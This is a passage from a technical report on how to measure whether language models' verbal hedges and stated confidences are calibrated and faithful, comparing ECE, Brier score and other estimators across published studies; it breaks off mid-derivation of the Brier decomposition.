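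Hedges in running text are harder to find because they may cover only part of a reply. If a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and that it thinks he was born in 1961, only the birth year is in doubt. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) therefore treat a reply as a list of assertions, each with its own level of certainty. They also reject recording only whether a hedge is present, because that would treat "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" the same.

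Some qualifying phrases have little to do with doubt. In one example, a model asked to hedge began its answer about when Mexico last played in a World Cup quarter-final with "As of my last update". That phrase concerns the age of the model's information more than the chance that the year is wrong.

### Three sources for the number

Suppose a model writes "probably" with 100 answers and 55 of them are right. If the researcher scores "probably" as 70% because survey respondents take it to mean that, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If the researcher instead uses the model's accuracy on earlier labelled questions that it answered with "probably", the value will be close to 55% and the model will look well calibrated.

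| Source of the number | What a low ECE then means |
|---|---|
| Survey of what people take the phrase to mean | A reader who takes the phrase at face value will be about right |
| Accuracy of answers with that phrase on held-out questions | The phrase goes with about the same accuracy on new questions |
| Score from a judge model that reads the reply | A reader will be about right, if the judge interprets hedges as people do |

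Tian and colleagues tried the first two with the same list of phrases. The table gives the ECE with survey values first and held-out accuracies second.

| Model (2023) | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.062 / 0.058 | 0.166 / 0.064 | 0.306 / 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.051 / 0.056 | 0.148 / 0.028 | 0.241 / 0.082 |
| Claude 1 | 0.053 / 0.074 | 0.253 / 0.089 | 0.443 / 0.139 |
| Claude 2 | 0.085 / 0.060 | 0.238 / 0.049 | 0.381 / 0.099 |
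| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.179 / 0.077 | 0.071 / 0.019 | 0.376 / 0.047 |

Scoring the phrases with held-out accuracies instead of survey values lowered the ECE in 13 of 15 cases. The two exceptions were GPT-4 and Claude 1 on TriviaQA, where the survey values already fitted well. With survey values, the phrases had a lower ECE than one-guess percentages in 8 of the 15 cases, so they had a clear advantage only when the researchers used labelled data.

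The held-out values did not improve how well the phrases ranked answers. Selective accuracy fell in 13 of the 15 cases, usually slightly. One likely reason is that rare phrases get unreliable values. As Tian and colleagues describe their rule, even a phrase that appears only once among the calibration questions gets a fitted value, which would be 0 or 1.

A judge model can score hedges that don't come from a list. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability a reader would give it of being true, based only on the reply, and had Gemini Ultra estimate it. To check the judge, they rewrote 100 answers to include a hedge and found that the judge's scores generally agreed with a public survey about probability words.

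In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on 300 answers and found that the earlier study's scoring setup had a correlation of only 0.210 with the average human rating of each hedge. Their own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.665. They did not list Gemini Ultra among the judges they tried, so the low figure may come partly from using a different judge from the earlier study's. Even a correlation of 0.665 leaves more than half of the variation in human ratings unexplained, so judge scores are a rough substitute for asking people.

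### How readers interpret a hedge

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference in reliability between a model's own confidence and the confidence people place in it after reading its reply. A model with accurate internal confidence could still mislead people if its wording doesn't convey that confidence.

To isolate the effect of the hedge, Belem and colleagues (2024) used sentences such as "Bruce believes it is unlikely that their boss owns a blue car" and asked how probable the claim is from Bruce's point of view. Nobody can look up the boss's car, so the hedge is the only evidence. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama 4 Maverick, which they used as a judge. The probabilities it gave rose as the phrases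 went from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". This shows that the model ranks hedges in a sensible order, but not that it gives them the same probabilities people would.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) cites Belem and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that models and people interpret phrases such as "likely" differently. People also differ among themselves, so any single number for "likely" is a simplification. Hedging can still help readers. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues in which expressions of uncertainty reduced people's overreliance on a model.

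### A phrase as a distribution

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) argues that assigning one number to each phrase loses information, because a person who writes "high confidence" may mean a range, such as 80% to 100%, and two people may mean different ranges. The paper instead represents each phrase by a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. "Maybe", for example, could be Beta(2,2), a symmetric distribution that peaks at 0.5.

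An answer then no longer falls into a single ECE bin. If $w_{nm}$ is the probability that the phrase in answer $n$ gives to bin $m$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy in the bin is

$$\mathrm{acc}_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\, y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

With five equal bins, a "Maybe" answer is split among them in shares of 0.104, 0.248, 0.296, 0.248 and 0.104, from the lowest bin to the highest. If "Maybe" were instead given the single value 0.5, the whole answer would go into the middle bin.

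This method penalises vague phrases even when the model uses them perfectly, and its values aren't comparable with an ordinary ECE. Suppose a model writes "Maybe" every time and is right half the time. If "Maybe" is scored as a point value of 0.5, the ECE is 0. If it is scored as Beta(2,2), the accuracy is 0.5 in every bin, including those near 0 and 1, so with many narrow bins the ECE is about 0.19.

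In comparing phrases with stated probabilities, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each phrase's distribution with its mean. The models chose from 12 phrases with distributions generated by GPT-4o, and these distributions worked better than ones fitted to survey responses. Each cell in the table gives the stated probability first and the phrase second. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to accuracy on labelled questions.

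| Model | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | Brier after Platt scaling, SciQ | Brier after Platt scaling, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.20 |

Phrases had the lower ECE in all six comparisons, but the Brier scores after scaling were within 0.02 of each other. The phrases therefore seem to have corrected the average level of confidence without adding much information about which answers were right.

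Wang and colleagues applied the same method to people, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one hospital and treating the CT report as the truth. Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they wrote phrases like "possibly" and overconfident when they wrote "likely". Their calibration also varied by condition and by radiologist, so human experts don't give a phrase one fixed meaning either.

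### Calibration and faithfulness

Once a hedge has a number, researchers can compare it with two different things. Calibration compares it with correctness. Faithfulness, the measure Yona and colleagues propose, compares it with the model's own uncertainty, which they estimate by sampling agreement. For a reply with assertions $A_1, \dots, A_N$,

$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\big|$$

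Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the judge's decisiveness score and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the assertion. Suppose a model writes "I think it was 1961", the judge gives this a decisiveness of 0.7, and 14 of the 20 samples do not contradict 1961. Faithfulness is then 1. If the model states the year without a hedge, with a decisiveness of 1, faithfulness drops to 0.7. Neither result depends on whether 1961 is the correct year.

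Yona and colleagues give two reasons for leaving correctness out. First, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could only be calibrated by hedging everything equally, which would be useless to readers. Second, if a model has learned a falsehood from its training text and is confident in it, a calibrated hedge would misrepresent that confidence.

The second argument also implies a limit of the measure. If a model repeats an error in every sample and states it without hedging, its answer gets a perfect faithfulness score. Faithfulness is a reasonable test of whether a model's wording is honest, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs calibration. A faithful hedge helps that person only as far as agreement between samples predicts whether the answer is correct.

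Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Natural Questions and on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. They averaged faithfulness evenly over levels of confidence and called the result cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on this measure, which they used as the baseline. Without the even averaging, a model with an average confidence of 0.8 could score 0.8 by never hedging.

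With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, and the scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges usually helped little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but it fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples. Models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers that varied.

The baseline of 0.5 makes the models look better than they should. The first three rows of this table follow from the formula when confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

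| Behaviour | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Never hedging | 0.50 |
| Choosing a decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Giving every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, best result on PopQA | 0.63 |
| Gemini Ultra, best result on PopQA | 0.70 |

A model that hedged every answer to the same moderate degree would score higher on cMFG than every model in the study, although its hedges would carry no information. A rise in cMFG therefore doesn't show that a model has learned when to hedge.

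*MetaFaith* extends the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. When prompts didn't ask for uncertainty, average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each model and dataset raised the range to between 0.50 and 0.62. The paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, adds a system instruction that describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and lists examples of hedging language. On PopQA this raised GPT-4o mini from 0.57 to 0.75, the same score a model would get by always hedging to the same middling degree. An instruction with only the hedging examples reached about 0.69, so much of the gain came from the examples.

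Human annotators preferred these replies to replies from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time, which is some evidence that the replies also improved. But two models averaged 0.00 on HaluEval, a hallucination test, which would be impossible if their answers covered the whole range of confidence. So the averages must sometimes leave out empty confidence levels, and the 0.5 baseline doesn't hold in those cases.

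*MetaFaith* also reports that faithfulness is only weakly related to ECE. The ECE in that comparison measures the calibration of sampling agreement, so it doesn't show how well the hedges were calibrated.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model could use "fairly certain" differently from people and still be useful if it used the phrase consistently. A program could then learn that the phrase means, say, 62% for that model and translate it. Liu and colleagues (not the *MetaFaith* group) tested this consistency in seven models on seven question sets. They define the confidence of a marker, such as "fairly certain", as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. They measured it on training questions and checked it on test questions from the same set and from other sets. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

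| Model | Markers, same question set | Markers, other question sets | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of all seven models | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

Within a question set, markers had a lower ECE than stated numbers for every model except GPT-4o. On other question sets, stated numbers had the lower ECE for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison within a set favours markers because the researchers fitted the markers' values on labelled questions but left the stated numbers unadjusted. The results suggest that these values don't transfer well, so a program that translates hedges into probabilities needs labelled questions from the domain where it will be used.

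Much of the shift follows the difficulty of the questions. Marker accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on a question set had an average correlation of 0.76. If a model writes "fairly certain" about as often on hard questions as on easy ones, its "fairly certain" answers will be right less often on the hard ones. Word ratings also depend on the conversation, as in the earlier experiment that moved an answer between the assistant's turn and the user's.

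The ranking of markers by accuracy didn't carry over between question sets either. The rank correlation averaged 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. Small samples are part of the problem, because some markers appeared only ten times, but the average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only markers with at least 100 uses. Those common markers also had similar accuracies, so small changes could reorder them.

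Liu and colleagues count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had a marker with accuracy below 10%. This standard is too strict because several of the question sets offer answer options. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is 90% sure its answer is wrong should give the other answer.

### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

Hedges performed best in the largest comparison, in which Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. In a single prompt, they asked each model for a short step-by-step explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its answer if it was unsure. They measured stated confidence, hedging and token confidence from the same reply. They removed the number before Llama 4 Maverick scored the wording, and computed token confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities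 over the whole reply.

Averaged over all models, hedges beat the second-best measure by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. Individual results vary widely, as this selection shows. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated percentage | Token probability | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.663 / 0.526 | 0.579 / 0.570 | 0.356 / 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26% | 0.677 / 0.495 | 0.606 / 0.486 | 0.341 / 0.760 |
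| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.361 / 0.599 | 0.366 / 0.539 | 0.334 / 0.755 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.228 / 0.689 | 0.149 / 0.688 | 0.218 / 0.705 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.208 / 0.706 | 0.125 / 0.646 | 0.194 / 0.728 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.081 / 0.790 | 0.164 / 0.703 | 0.097 / 0.774 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 0.177 / 0.721 | 0.091 / 0.707 | 0.162 / 0.744 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.166 / 0.748 |

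Hedges outperform token probabilities by a wide margin only in the weakest models. In all five GPT models with available token probabilities, these had a lower ECE than the hedges, although the hedges ranked answers better.

The weak models' results are also suspect. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the requested format or left out any sign of uncertainty, and that the judge tended to score such replies as highly uncertain. Many of these replies were wrong, so the judge's scores matched correctness better than the models' hedging alone would justify. This would explain why hedges from Qwen3-0.6B separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than hedges from Qwen3-32B did. The study also dropped an average of 17% of replies because a program couldn't extract the answer or a confidence from them.

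The judge's scores may also reflect whether the answers were correct. Its instructions were to consider only the wording, but it was given the question and the explanation, and Llama 4 Maverick itself answers 79% of these questions correctly. If the judge gave lower scores to answers that looked wrong, the AUROC of "hedges" would improve even if the model hadn't hedged. Tao and colleagues' check of their judge can't reveal this problem because it used claims that nobody could verify.

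Token probability was at a disadvantage because it was averaged over the explanation and the fixed words of the format as well as the answer letter. In the experiment by Orgad and colleagues described earlier, including such extra tokens in the average lowered AUROC on trivia questions. The hedging study shows that hedges ranked answers better than a whole-reply average did, but it doesn't compare them with the probability of the answer itself.

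The full results also qualify the claim by Tao and colleagues that tuning improves all three measures. For all six sizes of Qwen3 listed in both base and tuned versions, tuning lowered the ECE of stated percentages but raised the ECE of token probabilities, for example from 0.324 to 0.418 for the 4B model. The ECE of hedges changed by less than 0.04 in either direction.

Tao and colleagues found that sampling agreement, with ten extra samples per question, had a lower ECE than hedges in all 12 Qwen3 versions. For the 32B model, the ECE was 0.082 for agreement and 0.218 for hedges. Agreement also ranked answers better than hedges did in models with 8 billion or more parameters.

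## What expected calibration error can hide

Most of the comparisons so far rank confidence channels by their ECE. The same confidences can have quite different ECEs, depending on how the researcher groups the answers, how many answers there are and how accurate the model is. These factors affect some channels more than others, so they can change which channel looks better calibrated.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

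ECE compares mean confidence with accuracy within each bin, so overconfidence and underconfidence cancel when they fall in the same bin. Suppose a model states 95% for 60 answers and gets 48 of them right, and states 85% for 40 answers and gets them all right. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall in separate bins. The first has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the second has a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1.00. Both gaps are 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. With five equal-width bins, all 100 answers share the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where the mean confidence is 0.91 and the accuracy is 0.88, so the ECE is 0.03.

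Splitting every bin in two never lowers the ECE, because the gap for a whole bin is at most the weighted average of the gaps for its halves. If ten bins are split into 20, the ECE on the same answers is therefore at least as high as before.

Stated percentages are especially prone to this problem because models write so few different values. The table gives the ECEs that Dai and Wang report on MMLU for confidence stated from 0 to 100.

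| Model | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 |

Dai and Wang write that the relative difference between using 10 and 20 bins is up to about 13% for GPT-5.2, but the figures in their table give 24% for GPT-5.2 and 26% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Sampling agreement has a related problem at the bin edges. With ten samples, every confidence is a multiple of 0.1, and ten equal bins meet at these multiples. Kim and Kang put a value on an edge into the higher bin, so 0.9 would share a bin with 1.0. If edge values went into the lower bin, 0.9 would share a bin with values just above 0.8.

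If a model uses only about 20 confidence values, the researcher can give each value its own bin, so that errors at different values can't cancel. But errors can still cancel within a single value. If a model states 80% for every answer and is right on all its science questions and 60% of an equal number of history questions, its ECE is zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a "grouping diagram" that can reveal this. It splits each bin into two groups of similar inputs, chosen to differ as much as possible in accuracy, and plots each group separately.

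### Small samples

A perfectly calibrated model rarely gets an ECE of zero, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, exactly seven will be right only 27% of the time. The average gap between accuracy and confidence in such a bin is 0.11, and ECE counts it as an error whether accuracy is above or below confidence.

For a calibrated model whose $n$ answers are spread evenly over $M$ bins, the expected ECE is roughly $0.31\sqrt{M/n}$. The table gives the resulting values.

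| Answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The ten invented answers used to introduce ECE in this report had an ECE of 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model with the same ten confidences would have an ECE of about 0.20 on average, so the example gives no real evidence of overconfidence.

This bias matters most for sampling agreement, because drawing many replies to each question encourages researchers to use fewer questions. With 50 questions, as in Ding's comparison of three channels on GPQA, a calibrated channel with evenly spread confidences would have an expected calibration error of about 0.14 in ten bins. The bias adds almost nothing to the error of a channel that is far too confident in every bin, because its gaps rarely change sign and the chance errors average out. Small samples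 therefore make the best-calibrated channel look worse and shrink its measured lead over the others.

Lane describes consistency resampling, a way to check whether an ECE is larger than chance would produce. The researcher draws a new set of confidences from the observed ones, with replacement, then randomly labels each answer "right" or "wrong", taking the probability of "right" from an assumed curve relating confidence to accuracy. If the curve sets accuracy equal to confidence, repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get. Ordinary bootstrapping resamples the answers together with their real labels to estimate how uncertain the measured ECE is.

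### Hard questions favour underconfident channels

ECE is never smaller than the difference between a channel's mean confidence and the model's accuracy. If every bin errs in the same direction, the two are equal:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \big|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\big|$$

In that case, the ECE depends only on the model's average confidence and its accuracy on the test. A channel with low confidence looks well calibrated on hard questions, and one with high confidence looks well calibrated on easy questions, even if neither gives any sign of which answers are right.

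This explains why, on hard question sets, Kim and Kang's token scores were better calibrated after the bare question, while on most easier sets they were better calibrated in the "Guess:" slot. The scores averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. If the scores in each context were consistently too high or consistently too low, the two contexts would be equally well calibrated at an accuracy of about 0.44, halfway between those averages.

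If a study finds answer probabilities better calibrated than stated percentages, the difference may therefore exist only because its questions were hard. The study could test this by reporting ECE separately for easy and hard question sets, or by giving the mean confidence and accuracy next to each ECE.

### Scoring the chosen option or all of them

On multiple-choice questions, a researcher can score the model's confidence in just the option it chose or in every option. Lane calls the first "confidence calibration" and notes that it is the most common kind. Stricter kinds require the probabilities of the other options to be calibrated too, which matters when an unlikely outcome is serious. A doctor may need to know whether the second most likely diagnosis has a 5% or a 25% chance.

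When studies pool every option into one set of bins, the ECE of letter probabilities falls for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a model gives its chosen option probability $c$, is right with frequency $a$, and spreads the rest evenly over the other $K-1$ options. If only the chosen option counts, the gap is $c-a$. If all options count, the chosen ones make up $1/K$ of the scores, and each of the others has a gap of $(c-a)/(K-1)$ in the opposite direction. For an overconfident model whose chosen and unchosen options fall in different bins, this gives

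$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{K}(c-a) + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{c-a}{K-1} = \frac{2(c-a)}{K}$$

With $c=0.97$ and $a=0.73$, the ECE is 0.24 for the chosen option and 0.12 for all four. With ten options it would be 0.05.

The ECE of separately stated percentages rises instead when all options are counted. A model that states 90% for every option has an ECE of 0.65 over all four. If its chosen answers were right 73% of the time, its ECE on those answers alone would be 0.17. Switching from chosen answers to all options would therefore halve the error of the letter probabilities and almost quadruple that of the stated percentages. The ECE of P(True) can move in either direction, depending on how probable the model rates the options it did not choose.

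### Errors in grading

ECE assumes the correctness labels are accurate, so grading mistakes show up as miscalibration. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer, while its token probabilities average 0.70 and are too low in every bin. The table shows what happens if the grader rejects some right answers, for example because they are worded unexpectedly.

| Right answers rejected | Measured accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, token probability |
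|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| One in ten | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| One in five | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

When the grader rejects one in five right answers, the perfectly calibrated percentage looks much worse than the token probability. Switching from containment to exact matching had a similar effect in Kim and Kang's experiments.

Grading errors are hard to avoid completely. For their test of supplied answers, Kim and Kang manually checked plausible "wrong" answers that closely resembled the reference answer. They accepted 26 of these as correct and removed 69 of 12,609 pairs. That share is small, but the check covered only near-matches.

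In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) graded free-text answers to 421 general knowledge questions. Two people judged each answer and a third settled disagreements. The researchers found two questions unsuitable. One asked about a political office whose holder had since changed, and the other, about *The Little Prince*, had a wrong listed answer.

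*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly multiple-choice questions to study calibration in over 100 languages, because automatic measures for grading open answers often disagree and can reverse a study's conclusions. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but researchers must again choose which options to score.

### Scores that are not probabilities

ECE can only be interpreted if the score is meant as a probability of being right. Moore and colleagues also calculate it for entropy-based measures, using 1 minus the normalised entropy as the confidence. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is split evenly between two answers. Its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the maximum possible is $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.8$. The normalised entropy is therefore 0.06 and the "confidence" is 0.94, although the model should be right at most about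 half the time. A high ECE for such a score is little evidence of how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors, and a low ECE may be a coincidence of how the score is scaled.

Moore and colleagues conclude that language models tend to be better calibrated than people, but they measured the two differently. For people, they averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over individual questions and got 0.226 on the multiple-choice version. For the models, they used binned ECE, which was at most about 0.1 for each model's best measure. Suppose people have an average confidence of 0.6 on each of two questions, and 90% of them get the first right but only 30% the second. The average gap per question is 0.30, but if both questions share a bin, the ECE is zero. The per-question average is never lower than the binned ECE for the same data, so the comparison is unfair to people.

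### Alternative estimators

Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics and says that researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper. The next table shows the results of several of them for the example of 60 answers at 95% and 40 at 85%.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal-width bins | Fixed edges at 0.1, 0.2 and so on | 0.15 |
| Five equal-width bins | Fixed edges at 0.2, 0.4 and so on | 0.03 |
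| Ten equal-mass bins | Ten answers in each bin | 0.15–0.19 |
| ECE-sweep, equal-width bins | Chooses the number of bins from the data | 0.03 |
| Kernel estimate, bandwidth 0.05 | Estimates accuracy from answers with nearby confidence | 0.13 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error | Largest running total of correctness minus confidence, divided by the number of answers | 0.06 |

*Equal-mass bins* each hold the same number of answers, so no bin is nearly empty. They work well for scores with many distinct values, such as token probabilities. But many answers share the same stated percentage, and the program has to split these ties between bins arbitrarily. In the example, the expected calibration error is 0.15 if the 12 errors are spread evenly over the bins at 95%, and 0.19 if ten of them land in the same bin.

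Equal-mass bins also change one of Dai and Wang's findings. The table gives the ECE on MMLU with ten bins for two confidence scales.

| Model and scale | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The 0–20 scale lowers the ECE by about 0.03 for both models with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with equal-mass bins. Dai and Wang point out that the 0–20 scale has the lowest ECE for every number of bins they tried, but those bins all seem to have had equal widths. Equal-mass bins could be hiding some errors, because they combine the rare low percentages into one or two wide bins, but the lower ECE is still weaker evidence for the 0–20 scale than it first appeared.

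*ECE-sweep*, which Roelofs and colleagues published in 2022, chooses the number of bins automatically. As Moore and colleagues describe it, the method adds bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next as confidence rises, and uses the largest number it reaches. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduces the bias from binning, because such drops in accuracy are often noise.

The method fails on the worked example. With up to six equal-width bins, the two groups share the top bin. A seventh bin would separate them, but accuracy would then fall from 1.00 in the lower group's bin to 0.80 in the upper group's, so the program stops at six and reports a calibration error of 0.03. The fall is unlikely to be noise, because if the two groups were equally accurate, the chance of all 12 errors falling among the 60 answers at 95% would be about one in 750.

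*Smooth ECE*, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with a kernel, so each answer counts towards the accuracy at nearby confidences, with less weight at those further away. This removes the sudden jumps that bins cause when a confidence crosses a bin edge, for example from 0.899 to 0.901. The method sets the kernel's width automatically, but a wide kernel can still merge different confidences, as wide bins do.

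*Root-mean-square calibration error* squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

Root-mean-square calibration error gives large errors more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does. If 90 answers fall in bins where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.02, and ten fall in a bin where they differ by 0.50, the ECE is 0.07 and the root-mean-square error is 0.16. The root-mean-square error suits uses where a few badly overconfident answers matter more than many small errors. But it also relies on bins, so overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can still cancel out.

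Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, measures the calibration of models' stated confidence with a root-mean-square error. On questions this hard, the error depends heavily on accuracy. A model that states 90% every time and gets 10% right has an error of 0.80. If a later version gets 40% right and still states 90% every time, the error falls to 0.50, although the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. Comparing calibration errors across generations of models on this benchmark therefore requires knowing their accuracies too.

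### When ECE and the Brier score disagree

The Brier score needs no bins, but it depends on accuracy in a different way. Zhou and colleagues give an example in their results for Mistral 7B, which use the probability of the answer token on translated MMLU questions. The last column of the table is not from their paper. It gives the Brier score, $a(1-a)$, for a confidence that always equals the overall accuracy $a$.

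| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.0% | 0.239 | 0.280 | 0.248 |
| Hindi | 1.6% | 0.398 | 0.062 | 0.016 |

The model's Brier score in Hindi is less than a quarter of its score in English, which makes its confidence look better in Hindi, while ECE makes it look much worse. The Hindi Brier score is low because the model is almost always wrong and its confidence is fairly low, so most of the squared differences are small. The Hindi score is about four times the constant's score, while the English score is 13% above it. The apparent advantage in Hindi therefore comes from the model's much lower accuracy.

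An accuracy of 1.6% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of the model's predicted tokens in Hindi were probably not option letters, so its confidence there partly reflects a failure to follow the format.

The Hindi ECE is also too high for a standard ECE. The square of the ECE can't exceed the Brier score, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. A Brier score of 0.062 therefore allows an ECE of at most 0.25. Zhou and colleagues may have averaged the bins without weighting them by size, so that a handful of answers could count as much as several hundred. The Hindi result would still be poor, since its Brier score compares badly with the constant's, but unweighted bins would make their ECEs hard to compare with those of other studies.

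A model with accuracy $a$ would get a Brier score of $a(1-a)$ if it always gave $a$ as its confidence. Dividing the model's actual score by this baseline is a simple way to compare models or languages with different accuracies. From Zhou and colleagues' figures, Llama 3.1 8B's Brier score works out to 26% below the baseline in English and 3% above it in Arabic. This supports their broader point that the model's confidence is less useful outside English.

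### How much the estimator changes a comparison

In Kim and Kang's experiments, the choice of estimator hardly affected the comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities. They replaced ten-bin ECE with a kernel estimate, the KS error and a simplified version of smooth ECE. The table shows how this changed the gap between the two across their 20 settings, with the token score read in the bare context.

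| Estimator | Average change | Largest change in one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimate | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| KS error | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| Simplified smooth ECE | 0.027 | 0.049 |

Moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed the same gap by 0.287, more than ten times the average change from any estimator. When the token score was read in the "Guess:" slot, changing the estimator had even less effect, moving the gap by 0.004 to 0.010 on average. Only one estimator changed which channel was better, in one setting (Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA). Changing the context reversed the comparison in eight settings with every number of equal-width bins from 5 to 50.

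This is probably because these channels were badly calibrated in a consistent direction. If a channel is overconfident in every bin, merging bins cancels no errors, and any reasonable estimator gives a value close to the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 in these tests, so the choice of estimator could make little difference.

The result may not hold for larger models with smaller errors. In Dai and Wang's figures for GPT-5.2, equal-mass bins reduced the ECE by 38%, from 0.082 to 0.051. A difference of 0.03 between two channels with errors of that size could therefore come from the bins alone. Kim and Kang's result supports fixing the scoring context before addressing the choice of estimator. When the leading channels are both close to calibrated, the comparison should also hold under a second estimator before anyone relies on it.

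## Calibration, ranking and selective prediction

Selective prediction, where a program accepts answers with confidence above a threshold and rejects the rest, depends on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. ECE doesn't measure this, even with perfect grading and ideal bins.

### Two channels for the same 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Channel A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Channel B gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.6 to every wrong one.

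| Channel | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.115 | 1 |

Channel A is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either all of its answers or none. Channel B's confidence is too low on the right answers and far too high on the wrong ones, yet a threshold of 0.8 accepts all 70 right answers and no wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer can push ECE towards zero.

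### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score prefers channel B because it rewards both calibration and ranking. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates the two. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$. The Brier score within the group is

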